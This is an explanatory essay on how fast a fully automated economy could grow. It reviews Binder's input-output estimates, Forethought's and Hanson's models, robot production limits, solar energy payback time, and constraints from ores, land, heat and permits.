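With more than one good, the calculation must include capital further up the supply chain. Suppose that an economy makes machines and steel, and that nothing wears out. Making $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of machines and uses up $0.40 of steel. Making $1 of steel a year takes $1 of machines, such as furnaces and rolling mills. The machine builders alone could duplicate their own equipment in half a year. But the steel they use requires another $0.40 of equipment in the steel mills, so the total is $0.90, and the growth rate is 1/0.90, or about 1.1 a year.

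Steady growth also requires a particular mix, here $0.40 of steel for every dollar of machines. An economy that starts with too many steel mills has to leave some idle until the machine builders catch up.

### Input-output tables

A real economy has far too many goods to analyze this way by hand, so economists use input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

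The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into tables. One entry might give the dollars of aluminium used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. The work takes years, and the latest full set covers 2017.

For an economy that reinvests everything, the condition for steady growth is

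x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every sector's yearly output. For each dollar of a sector's output, table A gives the amount of each good used up, B gives the capital required, and D gives the yearly replacement of worn-out capital. Each good's output must cover what production uses up, what wears out and what growth requires. With one good, the equation is 1 = 0.5 + 0.07 + 0.7g, so g is again 0.61.

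Rearranging the equation gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹ B x = (1/g) x

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. The left side is everything the economy would have to produce, directly and indirectly, to duplicate its whole capital stock. The right side is 1/g years of its current output. A theorem by Perron and Frobenius guarantees that only one mix of sectors satisfies this without any negative outputs, and that mix gives the fastest steady growth.

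### Growth with the methods of 2017

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this method to a fully automated United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of a series. Binder assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. The calculation covers 398 sectors and about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads and water systems.

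If labour costs nothing and factories keep their existing hours, the economy can grow at 0.61 a year. Running every plant around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance and tool changes, raises this to 0.85. Running every plant without any stops raises it to 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy to grow at a rate between 0.85 and 1.38. Machine shops would have to change a great deal to reach that range, since the average machine tool in the MachineMetrics data ran only about a quarter of the time.

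Robots and computers are not free, however. Binder's standard example is a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works 8,760 hours a year. If it replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in

$30,000 / ($30 × 8,760) ≈ 0.114 years

or about six weeks. Binder gives current prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and $30,000 is an estimate for mass production. At $100,000, the payback takes 20 weeks. A $30,000 robot as slow as the ones at ZhaoFeng, which take about two and a half times as long as a skilled worker to load a part, would need 15 weeks.

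At a wage that people earn today, a robot would earn back its price in six weeks, but this is not the doubling time for robots. The price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory. To double the number of robots every six weeks, the economy would have to double its robot factories and all their suppliers just as fast. The quick payback explains why investors would want robots, and why robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

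The robots also need computing power. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would probably match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that and runs around the clock, so it could replace about 130 people. Including its share of the data centre, it costs $425,000, which is about what those people would earn in two and a half weeks at $70,000 a year each.

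Adding robots and computing lowers the around-the-clock growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 18 months. But Carlsmith's plausible range extends to a hundred times the central figure. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth considerably, but did not expect such high costs to last.

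The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds further costs. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it, and the last column gives the doubling time when the factory runs around the clock except for stops.

| Cost added | Growth per year, 2017 hours | Around the clock, with stops | Every hour of the week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
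| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

**Mining.** Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so to double its stock of equipment, the economy would have to mine roughly as much again as in all of history. Binder expects the copper content of ore to fall from about 0.5% to 0.37%, so miners would have to dig up and crush about a third more rock for each tonne of copper. But poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil and gas matter much more because they require far more capital. The table's figures are based on all extraction needing twice as much capital as today, partly to allow for replacing fossil fuels. That may be too little, since Binder's own estimates of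 the growth rate for an economy powered entirely by solar or nuclear energy are 0.45 and 0.50, before any delays.

**Delays.** The table assumes that equipment waits an average of one month before it starts work and that building materials wait six. Because builders add materials gradually, a six-month average wait corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Tesla finished its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Epoch AI finds that new factories can take as little as six to nine months in China but more than two years in most Western countries. If construction took two years, the average wait would be a year, and growth before the mining costs would be about 0.59 instead of 0.66.

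**Consumption.** People will presumably want to use some of the output. Binder estimates how much with a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

growth = (r − ρ) / η

where r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is how much less people value consumption for each year they wait, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as they get richer. Binder's figures correspond to a ρ of about 10% a year and an η of 1.5. For an economy that could grow at 0.95, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.10)/1.5 ≈ 0.57.

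A commenter asked who would buy all this output, since a person doesn't need a new car every other day. Another replied that whoever controls the factories might use them for an arms race, which has no natural limit. Binder also thinks competition would discourage countries from consuming much. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.80 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice the size of the second after two years. For these reasons, growth might continue after most people had enough, but the von Neumann rate only gives the physically possible speed.

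### How reliable the estimate is

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using data with only 45 sectors. After excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked wrong, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States was 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed data. The result is therefore not unique to American industry, although all these countries use broadly similar methods. Binder couldn't find reliable data for China.

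The calculation covers 398 sectors, but the government reports capital for only about 70 broad industries. Binder therefore gives each sector the same capital per dollar of output as the industry it belongs to, so a maker of machine tools gets the same figure as a maker of tractors. If machine tools took twice as much capital per dollar of output as the rest of the machinery industry, the calculation would not reflect the difference.

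An average can also hide a bottleneck. One commenter expected advanced chip production to limit growth because it is extremely complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip factories in advance. That works in the case Binder was calculating, where the economy is already growing in the right proportions. It leaves open whether today's chipmakers could expand fast enough to reach those proportions, and Binder acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

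In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from 5% of output to nearly 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, since prices would change, but machines and metals would clearly have to make up a much larger share of the economy than they do now.

### Cheap labour and older methods

If labour became almost free, industries would soon stop using the methods of 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder therefore lets them switch, but only to methods that already exist or that people used in the past.

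Historical tables show that the US economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. Output per worker has risen greatly over that time, largely because each worker has more machinery. The von Neumann rate counts the extra machinery but not the labour it saves.

Suppose an old steel mill needs $500,000 of capital and ten workers for each million dollars of output, while a modern one needs $1.5 million and two workers. At today's prices, capital costs perhaps 10% a year in interest and wear, and a worker costs $70,000. Before materials, the old mill costs $750,000 a year to run and the modern one $290,000. In an economy growing at 80% a year, capital has to earn about 80% to be worth having, so with wear it costs 85%. Binder estimates that robots and computing would replace a worker for about 8% of the current wage, or $5,600 a year. The old mill would then cost $481,000 a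 year to run and the modern one about $1.29 million.

Binder found that 97 of the 398 sectors had products similar enough to compare with at least some of the older tables. An optimisation program then chose the cheapest method for each good from those used in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. For heavy industries such as metals, it tended to choose the oldest methods.

Long-lasting equipment becomes a bad investment for the same reason. Take a $100 machine that lasts 30 years and an $80 machine that does the same job but lasts ten. A simple estimate of the yearly cost is

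price × (interest rate + 1/lifetime)

At 5% interest, the durable machine costs $8.33 a year and the cheap one costs $12. At 80%, the durable machine costs $83 and the cheap one $72. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wears out, so that machine's later years hardly matter.

A factory without people needs no offices, canteen, car park or payroll department, and its vehicles need no cabs. Removing this capital raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 in the version of the model with shortened delays. Binder has the most confidence in this change.

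Binder also allows for better management, since the best plants get more from the same inputs than the average plant does. With all the changes combined, the central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every 4 to 8 months. If people consumed the share of output given by the Ramsey rule above, doubling would take about 7 to 14 months.

The upper part of this range rests on weak evidence. The AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become, without data on real redesigns. Many goods have also changed since 1947, and Binder did not recalculate the cost of poorer ores for the new methods.

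The older methods would also make growth depend more on capable robots. A 1947 machine shop needs less capital partly because machinists turn the handles, judge the cuts and measure the parts. Replacing them would take robots with a machinist's skills, whereas in a modern CNC shop the machine controls the cutting. If robots stay better at loading parts than at judging cuts, going back to 1947 methods might slow growth instead of speeding it up.

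### Why delays matter more as growth speeds up

If an economy doubles every year, a machine that arrives six months late joins an economy 41% larger than if it had arrived on time, so it adds proportionally less to growth. The same delay matters little when doubling takes 20 years.

To see how this limits the growth rate, suppose that capital produces new capital at a rate r, but that each new machine takes a time τ to start work. The machines starting work today came from the capital that existed τ years ago. If capital is growing at a rate g, that earlier stock was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

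g = r × e^(−gτ)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, the delay reduces growth by a larger fraction as growth speeds up, so growth rises less than in proportion to r. With a delay of half a year, an r of 0.6 gives growth of 0.47. Doubling r to 1.2 raises growth to 0.80, and doubling r again to 2.4 raises growth only to 1.27. The delay reduces the growth rate by about a fifth in the first case and by nearly half in the last.

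Once growth is fast, shortening construction therefore speeds it up more than before, and making machines more productive speeds it up less. Binder assumes that automated builders would match the fastest work anyone has demonstrated and wouldn't wait for permits. But concrete still has to harden and furnace linings still have to cure. Making an advanced computer chip now takes about 90 days. In an economy that doubled every four months, output would grow by about 68% in that time.

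### Estimates by other routes

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies how advanced AI might change the world, divides the process into three stages. In the first, people do the physical work, following instructions from AI. Forethought guesses that better individual work could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, for a total of about ten times. In the second stage, robots replace human labour and factories begin to copy themselves. In the third, nanotechnology, machines build things at the smallest physically possible scale.

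For the second stage, Forethought compares the $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturers added in 2022 with their $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, the capital would take about two years to produce its own value. Paying for robots would lengthen that time, but running day and night should more than compensate, and Forethought expects AI management to bring the doubling time down to a year or less. Forethought credits Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting this approach, so it is more a rough version of Binder's calculation than an independent check on it.

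Forethought also starts from the price of a robot. A robot that does the work of six people on $40,000 a year produces $240,000 of value a year, so a $100,000 robot pays for itself in five months. Unlike Binder's six weeks, this payback time is only the first step towards a doubling time. The price of a robot normally includes the cost of the factory spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in one year, the factory must pay for itself in about one year, which multiplies that part of the cost by ten. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one or two years, then shortens it to about a year to allow for cheap AI designers and managers. Elsewhere in the note, it expects "a few years", so the estimate of a year is probably best read as an order of magnitude.

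Forethought expects growth to accelerate from there, because unit costs tend to fall as production accumulates. It estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years, so something would have to stop the acceleration. Forethought looks to biology for a limit. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks, which is slightly slower than Feynman's Autofac. Animals show that something with a brain can reproduce quickly, but a self-reproducing economy also has to make materials such as steel, which animals don't.

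The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar figure much earlier by assuming something quite different. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), added machines that can do human jobs to a standard model of growth. Once the machines do all the work, the growth rate is

g = (a + s × p) / (1 − k − s)

where a is the rate at which general technology improves, p is the rate at which computer prices fall, and s and k measure how strongly output responds to computers and to other capital. Hanson's cautious figures are a = 0.01, s = 0.27 and k = 0.5, with computer prices halving every two years, so that p = 0.35. Growth is then 0.104/0.23 ≈ 0.45 a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

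Nearly all of this growth comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3% a year, the same rate as Hanson's economy with human workers. Binder's economy grows quickly even though computers never get cheaper, because Binder assumes that doubling every machine doubles output, apart from the extra cost of mining, whereas Hanson assumes diminishing returns. Since the two models get fast growth from different assumptions, their agreement on a doubling time of between one and two years is weaker support for that figure than it appears.

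Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why the answers depend so heavily on this assumption. In their simplest case, output is

Y = A × K + B × L

where K is capital, L is human labour, B measures how productive that labour is, and A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output and capital wears out at a rate d, capital grows at s × A − d. With s = 1, A = 0.5/0.7 and d = 0.1, this is the one-good economy again. If A improves as well, growth keeps accelerating.

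Adding a fixed resource such as land changes the long-run result. If land accounts for 5% of production, the economy eventually grows at a steady 20 times (1/0.05) the rate at which technology improves. If technology improves 1% a year, the economy grows 20% a year and doubles about every three and a half years. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' actual share below 5%, so Hanson's assumption of diminishing returns looks severe. Even so, growth at Binder's one-year doubling time would probably slow eventually unless technology improved.

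Trammell and Korinek review the theory and give no doubling time of their own, although Binder lists their paper among the estimates that agree with a doubling time of about a year. In their model, growth is rapid if A is large, and finding A requires data such as Binder's.

Automated research could also lead to very fast growth, even if much physical work still needed people. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple version of the model, growth becomes explosive within six years. This suggests that estimates based on today's machines might soon be out of date, though the model doesn't estimate how quickly factories could copy themselves.

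### If some work still needs people

Forethought, Binder and Hanson all get their fastest growth by assuming that machines can do every job that production requires. Binder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this is a disagreement about technology rather than economics. Binder's own figures also depend on a prediction about technology. An input-output table lists the copper and equipment that a wire factory buys, but not the knowledge of how to keep the dies from cracking. Binder replaces the people who have that knowledge with a quantity of robots and computers, assuming that AI can do what they did.

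Hanson did model a case where some jobs are left to people. If human-only work kept a 5% share of the economy, the doubling time would rise from 18 months to 27. The slowdown is mild because, in his model, more of everything else can partly make up for a shortage of people. It is much larger in weak-link models, where the scarcest task limits total output.

Binder considers a case in which people must still do one task in 20. The workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. At 14 months per doubling, that growth would take about five years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

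The argument is convincing if almost anyone can do the remaining work, such as plugging in cables, but much weaker if the work is finding out why a process fails once in 10,000 runs. If only one worker in ten could learn that job, production could only double before it ran short of suitable workers, and training them would take time.

Economic statistics should eventually show whether people are dropping out of production. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* tracks the share of spending on a product that goes to capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a $100 motor costs its maker $30 in wages and $50 in parts, leaving $20 for the factory's owners. If the suppliers' $50 is split equally between wages and capital, capital receives $45 in total, or 45% of the price. The share would reach 100% only if nobody along the chain earned a wage, which would mean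 that machines were making machines without people.

As of July 2026, this share was flat or falling slightly for electronics, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier this century. Two of the lab's 12 indicators, including capital's share of income in the whole economy, gave strong evidence of a transformation, but the lab found no decisive evidence overall. Trammell and Korinek also found little sign of self-replication in the supply chains for robots and computers. These figures show that the loop has barely begun to close, but they can't be used to predict how soon it might, because the share would stay flat until factories had replaced their workers, even if the robots that could do so were almost ready.

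## How growth would start and what would limit it

Today's economy makes too few machines and metals to double every year. In the fastest-growing mix of industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, primary metals make up 6.7% of output, compared with 0.6% today, and machinery makes up 17%, compared with 1%. Machinery output would have to double about four times to reach that share, even if no other industry grew. Automating services such as shops and dental surgeries would not by itself increase machinery output.

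In the second part of the series, Binder estimates how long the change would take, counting from the day when AI and robots can do every job.

### The first automated factories

Binder begins with a simple case. Investors put a share s of the economy's yearly output into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. The factories' capital, K, grows at the von Neumann growth rate g, plus whatever the investors add. If the rest of the economy keeps producing Y a year, then

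dK/dt = gK + sY

and, starting from nothing,

K = (sY/g) × (eᵍᵗ − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated factories also produce Y a year. If a dollar of yearly output takes κ dollars of capital, they need K = κY, which they reach after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

About 13% of US GDP goes into physical capital such as buildings and equipment, and Binder takes that as roughly the most that investors could divert. With g at 0.6 a year and κ at 3, close to the US ratio, the formula gives 4.5 years for the first doubling if investors divert the full 13%, and 12.5 years if they put in only 0.1% of GDP. (Binder's rounded figures are five and twelve.) Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 makes the first doubling take less than three times as long.

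The share matters little because the factories soon supply most of their own growth. Halving the investors' contribution sets the factories back by about one doubling, or a little over a year. The growth rate matters much more. Raising g from 0.6 to 1.2 would cut the 4.5 years to 2.8.

The start therefore wouldn't need a national effort. A tenth of a percent of US GDP is about $30 billion a year, and several technology companies already invest more than that. But the simple case assumes that the money buys the right things at today's prices. At 13% of GDP, the automated factories would take all the country's new buildings and equipment, and the ordinary economy couldn't replace what wears out, let alone keep producing Y.

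### The full model

Binder therefore also modelled the change with 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has. An imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and what new equipment it gets. The planner knows the whole future, which no real investor does.

According to the turnpike theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired goods near the end. What the planner ultimately wants therefore makes little difference until then. Similarly, a driver on a long trip takes the motorway even if neither the start nor the destination is on it.

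The model assumes 2017 production methods and fixed net exports, and its basic version also holds people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals then double within months because they start so small. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow most slowly because they are already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. Everything uses energy, so Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

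If plants keep their existing hours, utilities take 4.3 years to double. If plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix.

Those figures assume that new equipment starts work at once and that nobody's living standards rise. The table assumes that plants run around the clock, and shows what happens when Binder adds building delays and limits the share of output the economy may save, with the rest going to consumers.

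| Most that the economy saves | Average wait before new capital starts work | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. Binder's essay for general readers gives four years for the first doubling of electricity and two for the next.

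Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because machine builders and steelworks can't expand any faster. Saving less slows growth, and even 30% is a lot for the United States, where private investment is about 18% of GDP. If the economy saved only 20%, the first doubling would take nearly six years, not counting building delays. The basic version, with fixed consumption, requires people to save over 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, and Binder doesn't expect any real economy to do that.

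Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts would hardly help. The United States has roughly $50 trillion worth, but people are using most of it, and a house contains little that a steelworks needs. In the model, salvaging these parts brings the first doubling forward by a few months at most. Postponing purchases of cars, refrigerators and other durable goods has a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption.

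Real investors would compete with one another instead of following a plan. Binder expects them to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour, so physical goods would get more expensive before they got cheaper. Idle factories would reopen, and factory employment might rise during the boom. This resembles the first stage in Forethought's account, in which AI directs people who do the physical work.

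A commenter under *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the boom could lower wages as robots competed for jobs, while demand for energy and materials raised prices. Interest rates might also soar because investing in AI paid so well, leaving people who had moved to worse jobs unable to refinance their debts. The model doesn't include debt, so it can't be used to test this. These effects wouldn't make growth physically impossible, but they might turn voters against it in the years before output had risen much.

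The model may also miss shortages of particular products, such as advanced computer chips, because it divides the economy into only 71 industries. It groups all chips with much simpler electronics, so it would show no shortage as long as that industry as a whole could expand. One suggestion in the comments was that chips might hold back growth after the fourth doubling, if not at the first. Another was that large, older kinds of chip might be easy to scale up, even if the machines that print the most advanced ones were not.

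Order backlogs are a similar problem. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder leaves out the years that customers now wait for electrical transformers and turbines, because the wait comes from the queue and not from the time needed to build them. That is reasonable for an economy already growing in the right proportions, but less so at the start of a boom, when everybody orders at once.

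Two other simplifications affect Binder's estimate of early growth. The estimate may be too high because investors may need time to react and early automated building projects may be slow. It may also be too low, because the economy will probably have begun shifting towards robots, power plants and data centres by the time AI can do every job, and so would start closer to the mix it needs.

### Enough robots

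In the full model, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Epoch AI instead asked how many robots the existing supply chain could support.

Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that robots become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, when production might be about 200,000 a year. Human workers still build and run the factories. Most components would not limit production. A million humanoids a year, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes.

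The scarcest component is the reducer, a precision gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, typically including six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if all of them were used for that purpose. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, as making computer chips does, and Epoch AI thinks strong demand could raise output by a factor of 10 to 30.

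On these assumptions, Epoch AI thinks production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and could plausibly reach 5–10 million, but that exceeding 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

Binder's figure is the number of robots in existence, while Epoch AI's is the number built per year. If production grows at a steady rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million over three years, then doubles in the fourth, the total built in four years is about 22 million, close to Binder's figure. If production reaches only 3 million after three years, the total is about 7 million. Reaching Binder's figure therefore requires production at roughly the top of the range that Epoch AI finds plausible. All the robots would also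 have to go to the United States, since Binder models only the American economy and Epoch AI counts the world's production.

Epoch AI's numbers would be higher if robots helped to build robots, a possibility the study leaves out. Better hands would lower the numbers. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers adopted similar hands, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. A robot that only carries boxes can manage without such hands, but one that replaces carbide inserts might need them.

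History suggests that this pace is possible. Epoch AI found that US fighter plane production, using human workers and 1940s machine tools, grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, or doubled every eight months. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years, despite huge government spending.

### Energy payback time

An economy can't keep doubling faster than its energy supply, and it takes energy to build an energy supply. Energy payback time measures how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and supplies 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. If all of that energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels grows by a tenth a day, compounded continuously. In general,

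doubling time ≥ 0.69 × energy payback time

so these panels could double every seven days at best. Using any of the energy for something else would slow them down.

With today's technology, the limit is much tighter. In the fourth part of the series, Binder considers an automated economy that runs its factories around the clock and has no offices or canteens. If it keeps burning fossil fuels, it can double in about seven months. If it runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms, it takes 17 months to double. The power industry then takes about 19 months to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need, while steelworks and machine-tool makers replace themselves within weeks, so electricity is the main constraint in the solar case.

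Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there so it can last decades outdoors, but that durability is of little use in an economy that doubles every few months. Binder therefore designed a solar power system to last only one year.

The panel is a plastic film, rather like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil, which a machine unrolls and staples to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, turn sunlight into electricity. The whole panel weighs 100 grams per square metre and takes about 4.1 MJ per square metre to make. At a sunny site, where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, it delivers

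200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts

where 0.25 is the panel's efficiency and 0.8 allows for dirt, heat and other losses. At 40 watts, it produces 4.1 MJ in a little over a day.

With batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, much longer than without them. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into making the cables, converters, wires and steel towers. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust again, which wastes almost half of the electricity but requires very little expensive material.

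At this payback time, a system whose panels last only one year would need about 3% of its energy to replace itself each year. The plastic is a bigger problem, because supplying the world's present energy use would take about 67 million tonnes of carbon, mostly in plastic film that would need to be replaced or recycled every year.

### Counting the factories and the delays

The 10.4-day figure doesn't include the energy needed to build the smelters, cable works and other factories. When growth is fast, these factories have had less time to contribute to making panels, so that energy is spread over fewer of them. If capital grows at a rate g, its average age is 1/g, so when g is 0.05 a day, the average machine is 20 days old.

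Binder estimated this for 36 processes. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 million MJ to build and produces metal that takes about 62 million MJ a year to make, so the energy passing through the cell matches the energy in it after about 16 days. Adding up all the processes gives a payback time, in days, of

10.4 + 154g

The energy supply grows at one divided by its payback time, so

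g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.054 a day. The doubling time is then about 13 days instead of seven.

Delays lengthen the energy supply's doubling time further, as they do for the economy as a whole. If the supply doubles every 16 days, each unit of energy spent 12 days early means giving up 2^(12/16), or 1.7, units later. Refining copper with electricity takes about a week, and a new furnace may need another week or two to warm up, because its lining cracks if it heats too fast. A solar field finished at sunset produces no power until morning.

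With these delays, the doubling time for the 1,000 km system rises to 16 days. Materials also sit in trucks and warehouses, typically two or three times between the mine and the finished system. A few days at each link would exceed the processing time. Binder tried several layouts, with delays of up to 12 days at every link, and the shortest possible doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

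This is only an upper limit on growth. Energy would not prevent an economy from doubling every few weeks, but other constraints might. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips could be harder to scale up because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. An advanced chip takes 90 days to make, three times the longest doubling time in Binder's range.

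The design is also untested. Its perovskite panels are not yet in large-scale use, and one battery catalyst that has to last a year has run for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped to design the system and estimated the size of most of the factories, which are generally lighter than today's. When Binder instead used the amount of capital that industries have now, the doubling time before delays rose from 13 days to 32. This increase is smaller than one might expect, which suggests that the result depends mainly on the thin panels and not on optimistic assumptions about the factories.

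A commenter on Forethought's note proposed avoiding long supply chains by breeding small, fast-growing biological robots and merging them into larger ones, which could then build ordinary factories. Some algae double every couple of hours, much faster than any solar farm could. But Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity, carry energy over long distances or hold up a large structure. Advanced nanotechnology might do better, and Binder can't rule out that it could double energy production in several days if it needed no long power lines.

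### Ores, land and heat

Binder's solar power system needs small amounts of several rare elements. Amounts in the table are in millions of tonnes. The world now uses roughly 18 terawatts (TW) of energy.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 0.19 at most |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
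| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium would run out first, at about 60 TW, less than two doublings from today, though Binder thinks designs without it should be possible. Seawater could supply plenty of iodine, at a higher cost. Tin reserves would last until nearly 500 TW. Copper would last until about 1,100 TW if it were used for nothing else, but an economy that large would also need copper for motors.

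Reserves are only what miners can profitably extract now, so running out of them usually means moving to poorer ore. For copper, there may be a limit to how poor the ore can get. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a 1976 argument by Brian Skinner that below about 0.1% copper, the metal stops forming grains that a mill can separate. Its atoms are instead scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the size of today's would mine ore with about 0.15% copper, which is close to that limit. Aluminium could replace much of the copper. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium ore is abundant.

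Some metals have no equally good substitute. Strong magnets that must work at high temperatures contain dysprosium. Miners could obtain large amounts of it only by processing 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths. Motors can use ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

One commenter calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, and noted that electronics need gold. The gold problem looks manageable, because electronics use roughly 300 tonnes a year and people already hold more than 200,000 tonnes, mostly as jewellery and bars.

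Oil is a tighter limit. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the economy with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and growing it fivefold at least 2,500 billion. A commenter replied that factories already turn coal and natural gas into oil. Binder agreed that oil has plenty of substitutes and said the limit applies only to present methods. There is enough coal for a much larger economy, though burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

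Solar power needs land instead. At 40 watts per square metre, and ignoring losses in storage and transmission, 18 TW would take 450,000 km², about the area of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 TW. That is a little over eight doublings from 18 TW, so an economy that doubled every year would run out of land in less than a decade, and one that doubled every month in less than a year.

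Waste heat could become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight. If nuclear or fossil power released 1% of that, or 1,200 TW, the direct warming effect would be about 60% as large as that of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would reach that level after six doublings from today's. Solar panels add less heat because much of the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat mainly where they cover pale surfaces such as desert sand, which would otherwise reflect much of the light. Neither land nor heat would stop the first few doublings, but both would stop growth on Earth long before the thirty doublings needed to turn one Autofac into a billion.

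### Permits, politics and consumption

Binder's fastest building times include no time for permits. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, if materials for new structures waited two years on average instead of six months, steady growth would fall from 0.66 to 0.48 a year, and the economy would take 17 months to double instead of 13. Permit delays slow growth less if they come before firms buy materials, because no materials sit idle. But firms then have to apply early. If approval takes two years and the economy doubles every year, they have to apply now for the power plants that an economy four times as large will need.

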